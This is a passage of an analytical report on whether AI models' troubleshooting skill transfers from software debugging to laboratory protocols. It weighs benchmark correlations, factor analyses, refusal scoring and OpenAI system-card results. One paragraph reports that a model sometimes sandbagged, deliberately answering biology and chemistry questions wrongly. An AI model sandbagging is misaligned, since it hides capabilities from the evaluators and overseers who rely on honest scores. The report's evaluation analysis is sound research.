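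The tools helped little with the yield questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made seven tool calls before predicting 88%, but they returned formulas, molecular weights and similar facts, and nothing about yield. A quantum-chemical calculation could in principle estimate how strongly the additive binds to palladium, but the model would first have to identify the additive as a possible problem and then set up a difficult calculation correctly.

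A calculation can also finish normally and still be wrong. In one Crucible task, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning completed all six calculations, but it used settings unsuitable for a negatively charged molecule and reported an incorrect energy. A tool can make up for some missing knowledge, but the model still needs enough chemistry knowledge to choose the right calculation and recognise a bad result.

### Automated laboratories that try again

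An automated laboratory can test a proposed repair by running the reaction. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes one that makes solid inorganic materials. When a synthesis fails, a program called ARROWS uses calculated reaction energies to choose a different route to the same material. The calculations supply some of the chemical knowledge that a language model might lack. But ARROWS can find a working route without establishing why the first one failed, so its success would not be clear evidence of diagnosis.

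*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an organic synthesis facility where an AI agent runs experiments and modifies the protocols when necessary. The facility handles seven types of reaction and makes tens of compounds a day, with average success rates of 50% to 88% depending on the type of reaction. These rates combine syntheses that worked the first time with any that the agent or a person rescued.

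Results from a working laboratory are valuable because written tests can be misleading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study of AI agents that designed, ran and analysed experiments, in which agents that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do competent laboratory work. But a laboratory's results also depend on its robots, its software and the people who step in when something goes wrong. Kumar and colleagues argue that reported syntheses are hard to interpret without counts of failures, recovery attempts and human interventions.

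No figure was found for the share of recoveries made by people at any of these laboratories, and that share could greatly change how their results should be interpreted. Suppose 70 of 100 syntheses work the first time, people rescue 15 of the failures and the agent rescues 3. The laboratory would report a success rate of 88%, even though the agent had rescued only 3 of the 30 failures.

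## Correlating scores across many models

Public tests exist for debugging and for biological protocols, so an evaluator can give both to many models and see whether the same models do well on each. Calculating the correlation takes minutes, but interpreting it is harder because nearly all test scores rise as models improve, so they correlate even when they depend on different skills.

### Building the table

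The evaluator starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. The table needs a debugging test and a protocol test with formats as similar as possible, along with a test of biology knowledge alone. It also needs several tests of other abilities, such as mathematics and reading long documents, to measure general ability. Chemistry has no diagnosis test yet, but it can be added once someone builds one.

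Existing tables of model scores have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the cells. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* has a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks that is 42% full. The gaps follow a pattern, since old models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers have stopped running new models on the older ones.

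Some analysts estimate missing scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates each one from the five most similar models. This is reasonable for a broad picture of many benchmarks but risky for testing whether troubleshooting skill transfers. If two models score similarly on everything else, the method gives them similar protocol scores too, which assumes the link that the evaluator wants to test. It is safer to run every model on both troubleshooting tests.

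Refusals can distort the biology scores even when every model has one. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. A model that refuses half of the protocol questions and none of the debugging questions will look like a software specialist. The evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation twice, once with refusals marked wrong and once with them left out.

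Memorised answers can have the opposite effect. If one developer's training data includes many published benchmarks, its models will score well on several tests at once, and the evaluator may mistake this for a shared skill.

### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. The usual version (Pearson) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A rank correlation (Spearman) compares only the order of the models, so it works better when one test is near saturation and the relationship curves.

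Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. None of the categories was laboratory work. Still, an evaluator should expect debugging and protocol scores to correlate at roughly 0.7, because that is typical of any two benchmarks. A correlation of that size would therefore be very weak evidence that troubleshooting skill in particular transfers.

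Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden factors that would explain all the correlations in a table. A test's loading is its correlation with a hidden factor. If one factor explains everything two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor. It was the only factor to pass parallel analysis, which checks whether a factor is stronger than those that appear in random data. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a loading of 0.943 on the general factor, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, has a loading of 0.926. The product of the two loadings is 0.87, so a programming test and a science test should correlate very closely even if they share nothing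 except general ability.

Terminal-Bench is probably the closest of the ten benchmarks to debugging, because the model works through realistic tasks on a command line. Its loading on the general factor is 0.834, so that factor explains about 70% of its variance (0.834 squared). The other 30% is a mixture of noise and skills that the general factor misses. A transferable troubleshooting skill distinct from general ability would have to show up in that 30%, and that remainder would have to correlate with the equivalent part of a protocol test, which the ten benchmarks don't include.

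Other studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. Kearns points out that this method has no term for measurement error, so it counts quirks of a benchmark's wording as part of a model's ability. Factor analysis gives each test its own error term, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies principal component analysis to the 19 models that have scores on all five of its core tests, and finds that the main component captures 90% of the variance. The equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%. In Epoch AI's analysis, which uses a more varied set of benchmarks, the main component captures only about half of the variance.

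Ho and colleagues take a simpler approach and assume from the start that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this formula explains 71% of the variance on average.

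| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% of variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | Main component, 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | Main component, about 50%; a second of borderline significance |
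| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | One capability number per model | 71% explained, for tests with over 25 scores |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis that includes model size | The dominant factor looks like a proxy for size |

Studies differ in how many factors they find. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. A factor depends on the tests and models analysed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, for example, HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, has a weight of 0.45 on the main component of the five core tests but only 0.20 in an analysis of six tests and nine models.

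Epoch AI's second component is the most interesting result for this question. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scores lowest. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A developer's priorities therefore seem to affect its models' scores, although both Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues consider the evidence weak.

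Aider polyglot, a coding test, has one of the highest weights on Epoch AI's main component, so programming skill mostly rises with everything else. Scores on tests that require a model to carry out a long task step by step rise less closely with the rest. A debugging test in which the model runs code and tries several repairs might resemble these long-task tests, whereas a protocol test that asks for one written answer would not. This difference alone could lower the correlation between debugging and protocol scores.

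### Small samples, model families and shared growth

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but the sample is too small to show much. If the correlation rests on only five models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.87 to 0.89. If it comes from the nine models in the six-test analysis, the interval still runs from −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also a newer test, so the models that have taken it probably cluster near the top on HumanEval, which would lower the correlation further.

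High correlations from small samples are just as suspect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a correlation of 0.87 between two tests of visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. Ho and colleagues found that one mathematics benchmark was a better predictor of how long a task models could complete than their combined capability score was. They warned that this might only be because so few models, about ten, had both results.

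Small samples also exaggerate general factors. If five tests had nothing in common, the main component would capture 20% of the variance in a very large sample. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* shuffles each test's scores among the models to remove any real correlation between tests. In one shuffle out of twenty, the main component still captured at least 41% of the variance with 19 models, and at least 58% with seven.

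The real components are well above these limits, so some general factor is almost certainly present. Changes in its strength are much less certain. The paper's title refers to a fall from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. The suggested explanation, that developers began to specialise, is plausible, but with so few models, replacing one or two could change the percentages considerably.

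Testing many models doesn't guarantee a large sample of independent ones either. The public leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and many entries on such a list are modified copies of one another. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and that after controlling for general ability, 80% of the remaining variation in each score is between developers rather than among one developer's models. For estimating the remaining correlation, those 40 models are worth about 11 independent ones. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis with each developer left out in turn. If the correlation disappears when the Claude models are excluded, it reflects Anthropic's choices more than troubleshooting skill.

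Even unrelated skills correlate across models if newer models are better at both. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, release date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% of the variance in GPQA Diamond. This shared growth alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two tests. As Epoch AI notes, a comparison of models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will rank them in much the same order on almost any test.

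An evaluator can remove the trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this, the average correlation between the five tests falls from 0.82 to 0.71, and the main component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. Shared improvement over time therefore inflates the general factor but does not account for all of it.

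Model size could account for much of the rest. Developers often release a large model and a small one within weeks of each other, and the large one usually does better on everything, so controlling for release date doesn't remove this difference. Kearns treats the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it) as a cause of its capabilities. This fits the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappears. His data come from a single collection of reasoning puzzles and from open models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Size probably matters more across that range than it would among the leading models of one year.

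Controlling for model size is hard because developers often keep it secret. Only 13 of the 39 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* have a published parameter count. It is also unclear whether evaluators should control for size. If larger models are better at both debugging and protocols because of a single underlying ability, controlling for size discards part of the evidence for that ability. But if larger models just store more facts about every subject, failing to control for size makes separate knowledge look like a common skill. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is true, so evaluators should report it with and without the control.

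### Removing general ability

A partial correlation does for general ability what the trend calculation does for release date. The evaluator predicts each model's debugging score from its general ability, does the same for its laboratory score, and correlates the two sets of leftovers. With D for debugging, L for the laboratory test and G for general ability, the formula is:

r(DL, holding G constant) = (r_DL − r_DG × r_LG) / √((1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_LG²))

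In an invented example, debugging and laboratory scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.90 with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 between the two scores, which leaves 0.04. Dividing this by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 gives a partial correlation of 0.21.

Most of the 0.85 correlation disappears when one variable is held constant, and what remains is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate an interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 4) when one variable is held constant and n is the number of models. With ten models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.77. The data are therefore compatible with a strong shared skill, no shared skill, or a trade-off in which models that are better at debugging software are worse at laboratory troubleshooting.

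An evaluator would need about 90 independent models for the interval around an estimate of 0.21 to exclude zero, and about 175 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of that size. Few organisations could run that many models through a test with expert-written questions, and many of the models would belong to the same families, so they would not be independent.

It is easier to get a large sample of people than of AI models. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), 100 participants each attempted three programming tasks by telling an AI model what to build. Computer science achievement still correlated with performance at 0.28 after controlling for general cognitive ability. Writing skill correlated at 0.29 before that adjustment and 0.19 after it, which was no longer statistically significant. The confidence intervals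 for the two adjusted correlations, roughly 0.09 to 0.45 and −0.01 to 0.37, overlap so much that even this sample can't show whether computer science achievement mattered more than writing skill.

Even a slight error in the measure of general ability can create the appearance of a small troubleshooting skill. Suppose debugging and laboratory scores share nothing except general ability, and each correlates with it at 0.92, so they correlate with each other at 0.85. The evaluator can't observe general ability directly, so she uses an average of other tests that correlates with it at 0.98. Each troubleshooting score then correlates with that average at about 0.90. These are the same correlations as in the invented example, so the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.21, even though the true one is zero.

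The opposite error occurs if the evaluator extracts general ability from a set of tests that includes the two she is comparing. After removing the main component from its five core tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But the main component is almost an equal average of those five tests. A model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on others, so its leftover scores add up to roughly zero. If the leftovers vary equally across the five tests, this forces an average correlation of −0.25, so the arithmetic would produce about the reported figure without any trade-off.

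Some pairs of benchmarks remain correlated after the general factor is removed. HumanEval and GSM8K still correlate at 0.53, even though removing the factor pushes the average correlation below zero, and they correlate at 0.90 when the paper removes only the time trend. Writing a short program and doing school arithmetic both involve carrying out a series of steps without error, which may also help a model catch inconsistent quantities in a protocol. Other correlations vary widely between periods. After each period's own general factor is removed, competition mathematics and graduate science correlate at 0.92 among seven models from one period and at 0.13 among seven from the next.

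An evaluator could use Ho and colleagues' formula to calculate leftovers for troubleshooting. They would estimate each model's capability from the other benchmarks, then use the S-shaped curve to predict its debugging and protocol scores. If the formula predicts 70% on a debugging test and the model gets 78%, its leftover is 8 percentage points. The curve flattens near the maximum score, so a strong model doesn't appear to lack a special talent merely because it has no room left to improve.

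### The missing correlation

A search of the web and research preprints found no published correlation between a coding test and a test of biological or chemical troubleshooting, though a narrow search could have missed one. OpenAI publishes its models' scores on both kinds of test, but those models are successive releases from one developer.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) comes closest to a cross-developer comparison, giving four models' scores on BioLP-Bench. This benchmark covers 11 laboratory techniques, including PCR. The model has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes, so it can't succeed just by pointing out anything unusual.

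| Model | BioLP-Bench score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% ± 3.1 |
| Code World Model | 17.7% ± 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% ± 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% ± 2.3 |

Qwen3-Coder, a model built for programming, has the lowest score of the four. This hints that coding skill isn't sufficient, but the models also differ in size, training data and age. Four models are too few to support a correlation, even if each had a matching debugging score. All four also score too low to reveal much about current models.

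The evidence about knowledge is better. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' general capability with their scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Models that are more capable overall tend to know more in these three fields. The paper reports this as a strong negative correlation because it reverses the WMDP scores, so that knowing less counts as better. The questions test recall of facts, not diagnosis, so the result concerns only one of the abilities that troubleshooting requires.

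### Why a general factor fits both hypotheses

That ingredient is enough to explain a general factor without any shared method. In the earlier toy model, a score is the product of k, the chance that an AI model has the knowledge a question requires, and m, the chance that it then reasons correctly. Suppose three successive AI models score 40%, 60% and 80%, and each gets the same score on debugging, failed PCRs and failed syntheses.

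If troubleshooting is a general skill, all three models might know everything they need, and m might rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. If it is domain knowledge, all three might reason perfectly, and k might rise through the same values in every field because each new model had more training data about software, biology and chemistry. Both cases produce the same scores, and therefore the same correlations, loadings and share of variance explained by the general factor, so no analysis of those scores could distinguish them.

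Epoch AI draws the same distinction for AI progress as a whole. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI counts its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily between fields.

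A middle possibility is sampling theory, which psychologists have discussed for a century. In this theory, every test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests happen to share some of them. Debugging a program and diagnosing a failed PCR both require a model to read a long text closely, do arithmetic and keep to the requested answer format. A model that improves at these will do better on both tests, so the scores would correlate even without a general ability or a common method of finding faults.

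The evaluator can learn somewhat more by checking whether, after removing general ability, protocol scores correlate more strongly with debugging scores than with scores on a plain test of biology knowledge. She should find that they do if the general-skill hypothesis is right, and the reverse if the domain-knowledge hypothesis is right. But suppose she tests 30 models and finds partial correlations of 0.2 with debugging and 0.5 with biology knowledge. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.18 to 0.53 and from 0.16 to 0.73, so the difference could be due to chance.

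She could also add a test of method that needs almost no subject knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapts one from clinical psychology. The model sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to detect when the rule changes. One measure counts how often the model returns to a rule that the feedback has already shown to be wrong, which resembles the mistake of the PCR student who goes on blaming her template after the control has failed. If models that avoid this mistake with cards also do better than expected on both debugging and protocols, it becomes more likely that the two skills share a common method. However, the researchers have run the card test on only ten models and did not compare it with any test of troubleshooting.

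Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still correlate with general ability. Questions about unpublished laboratory protocols come fairly close to that description. If scores on them rose with general ability, the deep world would become more plausible, but only if developers had not bought similar protocols as training data, and they rarely disclose what they buy. Adding questions would make each model's score more precise, but it would not show what the model had trained on or increase the number of independent models.

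## Comparing related models on the same pair of tests

An evaluator who can't test 90 independent models can still learn something from two if they are closely related. Developers often take a general model and train it further for one field, such as programming. The two models usually share most of their training data and come out within months of each other. Across many models, differences in release date and general ability make almost any two benchmarks correlate, but those differences are much smaller between a general model and its specialised version.

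The evaluator needs to score both models on a debugging test and a protocol test. The coding model should do better on both tests if its extra training improved diagnostic method, but only on debugging if the training taught only facts about software.

Comparing related models is still not a controlled experiment, because developers change several things at once and don't publish their training data. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, is a typical case. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training it on real coding tasks to match human style, follow instructions exactly and rerun tests until they passed. Rerunning tests is close to troubleshooting, but OpenAI says the additional data emphasised style, and a model could get much better at style without any practice at finding faults. An unchanged protocol score would therefore show little about whether troubleshooting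 skill transfers. The addendum also contains no debugging or protocol scores for GPT-5-Codex.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.1

In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had beaten GPT-5.1 on all five of its tests of software and machine-learning work. Four of these involve producing something: commercial programming tasks, replications of research papers, data science competitions, and code changes that OpenAI's staff had made. Only the fifth, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, requires a diagnosis.

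On TroubleshootingBench, which of the two models ranks higher depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. GPT-5.1 scored highest when refusals counted as wrong, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored highest, at 40%, when they counted as correct. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 led "GPT-5.1-Codex" by 3 percentage points, but that is also the name of a separate coding model, so its lead over Codex-Max may be different.

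A gap of 3 points on 156 questions is about five questions. Suppose the two models disagreed only on those five, and GPT-5.1 answered all of them correctly. If the models were equally able, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in 16. Real models disagree on far more questions than that. If these two disagreed on 31 of the 156 (20%), the standard error of the difference would be about √31, or 5.6 questions, which is larger than the gap.

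The debugging side of the comparison is even weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A at that time was GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33%, or fewer than two of the 20 problems on average. OpenAI had earlier described GPT-5.2-Codex as level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably also led GPT-5.1 by less than two problems. The test therefore showed hardly any improvement in diagnosis that could have transferred to protocols.

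The clearer gains on the other four tests may have little to do with diagnosis. A feature called compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI credits compaction with much of the model's improvement on long cybersecurity tasks, but it would help far less with a protocol question that needs only a short answer. The model also started from an updated base that OpenAI had trained on tasks in software, mathematics, research and medicine. If its protocol score had risen sharply, the medical training would have been as good an explanation as the software training.

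### GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.2-Codex and the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking are more closely related, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than GPT-5.2 Thinking at replicating research papers and equally well at reproducing staff code changes. The two models scored about the same on TroubleshootingBench.

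The domain-knowledge hypothesis predicts this, but so does the general-skill hypothesis if the coding model was hardly better at diagnosis. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, TroubleshootingBench has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the true difference is at least about 10 percentage points. A coding model's diagnostic method would therefore have to improve a lot before this test was likely to show any transfer.

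On the virology test, by contrast, GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest of all the models OpenAI compared. Extra training in code did no visible harm to laboratory troubleshooting on this test, and it may have helped. Refusals could explain a lead of a few points. A larger lead would be harder to explain that way, but OpenAI shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't discuss the size of the gap.

GPT-5.2-Codex also scored four percentage points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The gap is only two or three questions, and both are coding models, so the comparison can't show how specialising in code affects laboratory skill.

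OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) provides a better contrast between software and protocols. It reports tests on simulated computer networks, where a model has to complete a multi-step attack and recover when a step fails. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12. But on TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

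The model therefore got much better at one software skill, attacking networks, with no obvious gain in protocols. But its debugging score didn't rise either, so the results are still consistent with the general-skill hypothesis. The improvement in attacking networks may have come from something other than better diagnosis.

### How refusals change the ranking

Related models can differ more in refusal rate than in knowledge. On the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. OpenAI attributes an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score to these responses.

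Suppose both models correctly answer 75% of the questions they attempt. The model that refuses 30% of the questions scores 52.5% if refusals count as wrong and 82.5% if they count as correct. The model that almost never refuses scores about 75% either way. Depending on how refusals are scored, an evaluator could conclude that coding training raised laboratory skill by about 22 points or lowered it by about 7, even though the two models are equally good.

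The real scores reverse in the same way. Refusals make almost no difference to GPT-5.2-Codex's score of roughly 73%, which is four points below the 77% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused 30% of the questions, so when refusals count as wrong it can't score above 70% and falls behind GPT-5.2-Codex. When refusals count as correct, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking passed the 80% expert baseline, which puts it ahead.

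OpenAI's rule is to count refusals as correct when deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. This makes sense for a company that wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. For comparing two related models, though, it favours the one that refuses more. Leaving refusals out of the calculation is usually fairer. If a is the score with refusals marked wrong and r is the refusal rate, then:

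score on answered questions = a / (1 − r)

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a is between 50% and 70%, so its score on the questions it answered was at least 71%. It could therefore be slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex or much better.

OpenAI gives both versions of each score for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can calculate the refusal rate and the score on answered questions. The calculation assumes that a refused question earned no marks.

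| Test | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals marked correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| SecureBio's virology questions | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |

The choice of rule matters most for the tacit-knowledge questions, because the model refused about 27% of them. It refused only 4% of the ProtocolQA questions, which cover routine protocols, and it stays below the threshold there whichever rule the evaluator applies.

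Leaving refusals out can bias a model's score, because models don't refuse at random. If a model mostly refuses questions about advanced techniques, the remaining questions may be easier, which would make its score too high. Evaluators can reduce this bias by comparing two models only on questions that both answered.

Models may also deliberately give wrong answers, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no reason to. Apollo found no sandbagging in GPT-5.4 Thinking unless the prompt supplied a goal, according to OpenAI. Sandbagged answers look like ordinary mistakes, so counting refusals does not correct for them. A later model could therefore appear to have learned some biology only because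 it sandbags less.

### A model trained further on biology

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 allows a test in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as GPT-5.5 further trained on life sciences data, for approved research organisations. On Labwork Bench, a private test of how changes to real protocols affect their results, it scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The questions range from troubleshooting to improving protocols that already work.

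OpenAI doesn't say how many questions the test has. If the two scores were independent samples, the test would need about 340 questions for a 7.4-point difference to be statistically significant. Because both models answered the same questions, fewer would be enough if they mostly got the same ones right and wrong.

Refusals could also explain some of the gain, since OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If GPT-5.5 refused 12% of the Labwork Bench questions and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused none, the two models were equally accurate on the questions they answered. A refusal rate that high seems unlikely for ordinary laboratory work, but OpenAI doesn't report the rate for this test.

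GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but scored lower on the virology questions. Fewer refusals should have raised its virology score, so they can't explain the drop. OpenAI says it hadn't specifically trained the model on virology. Most likely, the model learned about particular areas of biology in training. If it had mainly learned a better method of diagnosis, its virology score should have risen too, though a small drop could be due to chance.

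This result supports the domain-knowledge hypothesis more than any of the coding comparisons do. It suggests that further training in one part of biology may not improve troubleshooting even in another part. That makes it harder to argue that debugging practice would improve answers about failed PCRs, since software and biology are further apart. It's possible, though, that facts about proteins don't help with viruses but practice at finding faults might help with both. The comparison can't rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the extra training involved finding faults.

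The card doesn't show whether training in biology improves debugging. OpenAI gives no software scores and describes the model's abilities outside biology only as comparable to GPT-5.5's, which could still mean a difference of several points. It also says the model's cybersecurity skills are at or below GPT-5.5's level. That gives no sign of transfer to software, but attacking a computer system is a different skill from debugging.

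### Scores by release

The table lists, in order of release, what OpenAI states in words about each model's debugging and protocol scores. A dash means no figure was found. Reading values from the bar charts in the system cards would fill some of the gaps.

| Model | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | TroubleshootingBench | Another protocol or laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | — | — |
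| GPT-5-Codex | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1 | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Highest of those compared, with refusals marked wrong | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Above GPT-5.1 | 40%, with refusals marked correct | Tacit knowledge: 77% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | — | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Tacit knowledge: over 80%, with refusals marked correct |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | About the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking | Tacit knowledge: about 73% |
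| GPT-5.3-Codex | Slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex | About the same as both GPT-5.2 models | Tacit knowledge: over 80%, with refusals marked correct |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Below GPT-5.2-Codex | Slightly above earlier models | Tacit knowledge: over 80%, with refusals marked correct |
| GPT-5.5 | — | — | Labwork Bench: 55.8% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Not reported | At or above GPT-5.5 | Labwork Bench: 63.2% |
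| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | Not run | Above 36.4% | ProtocolQA: 44.14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 48.44%, with refusals marked wrong | ProtocolQA: 41.36%, with refusals marked wrong |

No row has a score for both debugging and TroubleshootingBench. In March 2026, the best model at debugging was a coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, while the best on TroubleshootingBench was a newer general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. This would be expected if the two skills were largely separate, but a difference of one or two problems on OpenAI-Proof Q&A could have changed the order.

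OpenAI skipped its AI self-improvement tests, which had included OpenAI-Proof Q&A, for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol because it judged the model's abilities similar to those of the July version (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). This is reasonable for a safety decision, but it means there is no debugging score to compare with the new protocol scores.

The same update includes a smaller related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol completed 10 of 12 simulated network attack scenarios, and Luna completed 8 of 13. On the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI reports that both passed the 80% threshold when refusals counted as correct, with Luna slightly ahead at 82.97%. Luna was therefore weaker at this kind of software work but scored at least as well on one laboratory test, though it might have been ahead only because it refused more often. Sol did better on ProtocolQA.

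GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar split. OpenAI describes Astra as a significant advance in cybersecurity. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored nearly 3 points below the August version of Sol when its refusals were marked wrong, and about a point above it when they were marked correct. OpenAI doesn't specify which rule it used for Sol's score. In separate tests that left refusals out, SecureBio found the two models almost equal on questions about human pathogens (65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol) and Astra behind on another test, WCB (61.6% to 67.6%).

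Astra's higher cybersecurity skill evidently did not bring an equal improvement in laboratory knowledge. But these are successive flagship models, and OpenAI may have changed almost anything between them. The human-pathogen questions also don't test only troubleshooting, and neither company reports a debugging score alongside them.

### What the system cards leave out

Results from different cards are hard to combine because OpenAI usually reports a protocol score without an interval or the number of attempts. Astra's TroubleshootingBench score of 48.44% would be 75.6 of the 156 questions, so it must be an average over repeated attempts or leave some questions out, but OpenAI doesn't say which. The 8.33% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A could be five correct answers in 60 attempts at the 20 problems. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem, but they don't make the 20 problems more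 representative of debugging in general.

The same model's score can also change from one card to the next. On a safety test about mental health, OpenAI reported 0.519 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and 0.597 in December. That test doesn't measure troubleshooting, but the shift of about 8 points is larger than most of the differences between coding models and their relatives. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those published at launch. An evaluator should therefore compare two models using scores from the same card.

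The tests and their expert baselines also change. OpenAI used 350 virology questions in August 2026 and 322 in September. It describes 22.1% on that test as the median expert score in some cards and as the mean in others. On ProtocolQA, it first describes 54% as a consensus score, meaning the score of the experts' most common answers, and later as the 80th percentile. A model's margin over "the experts" therefore depends on which description is correct.

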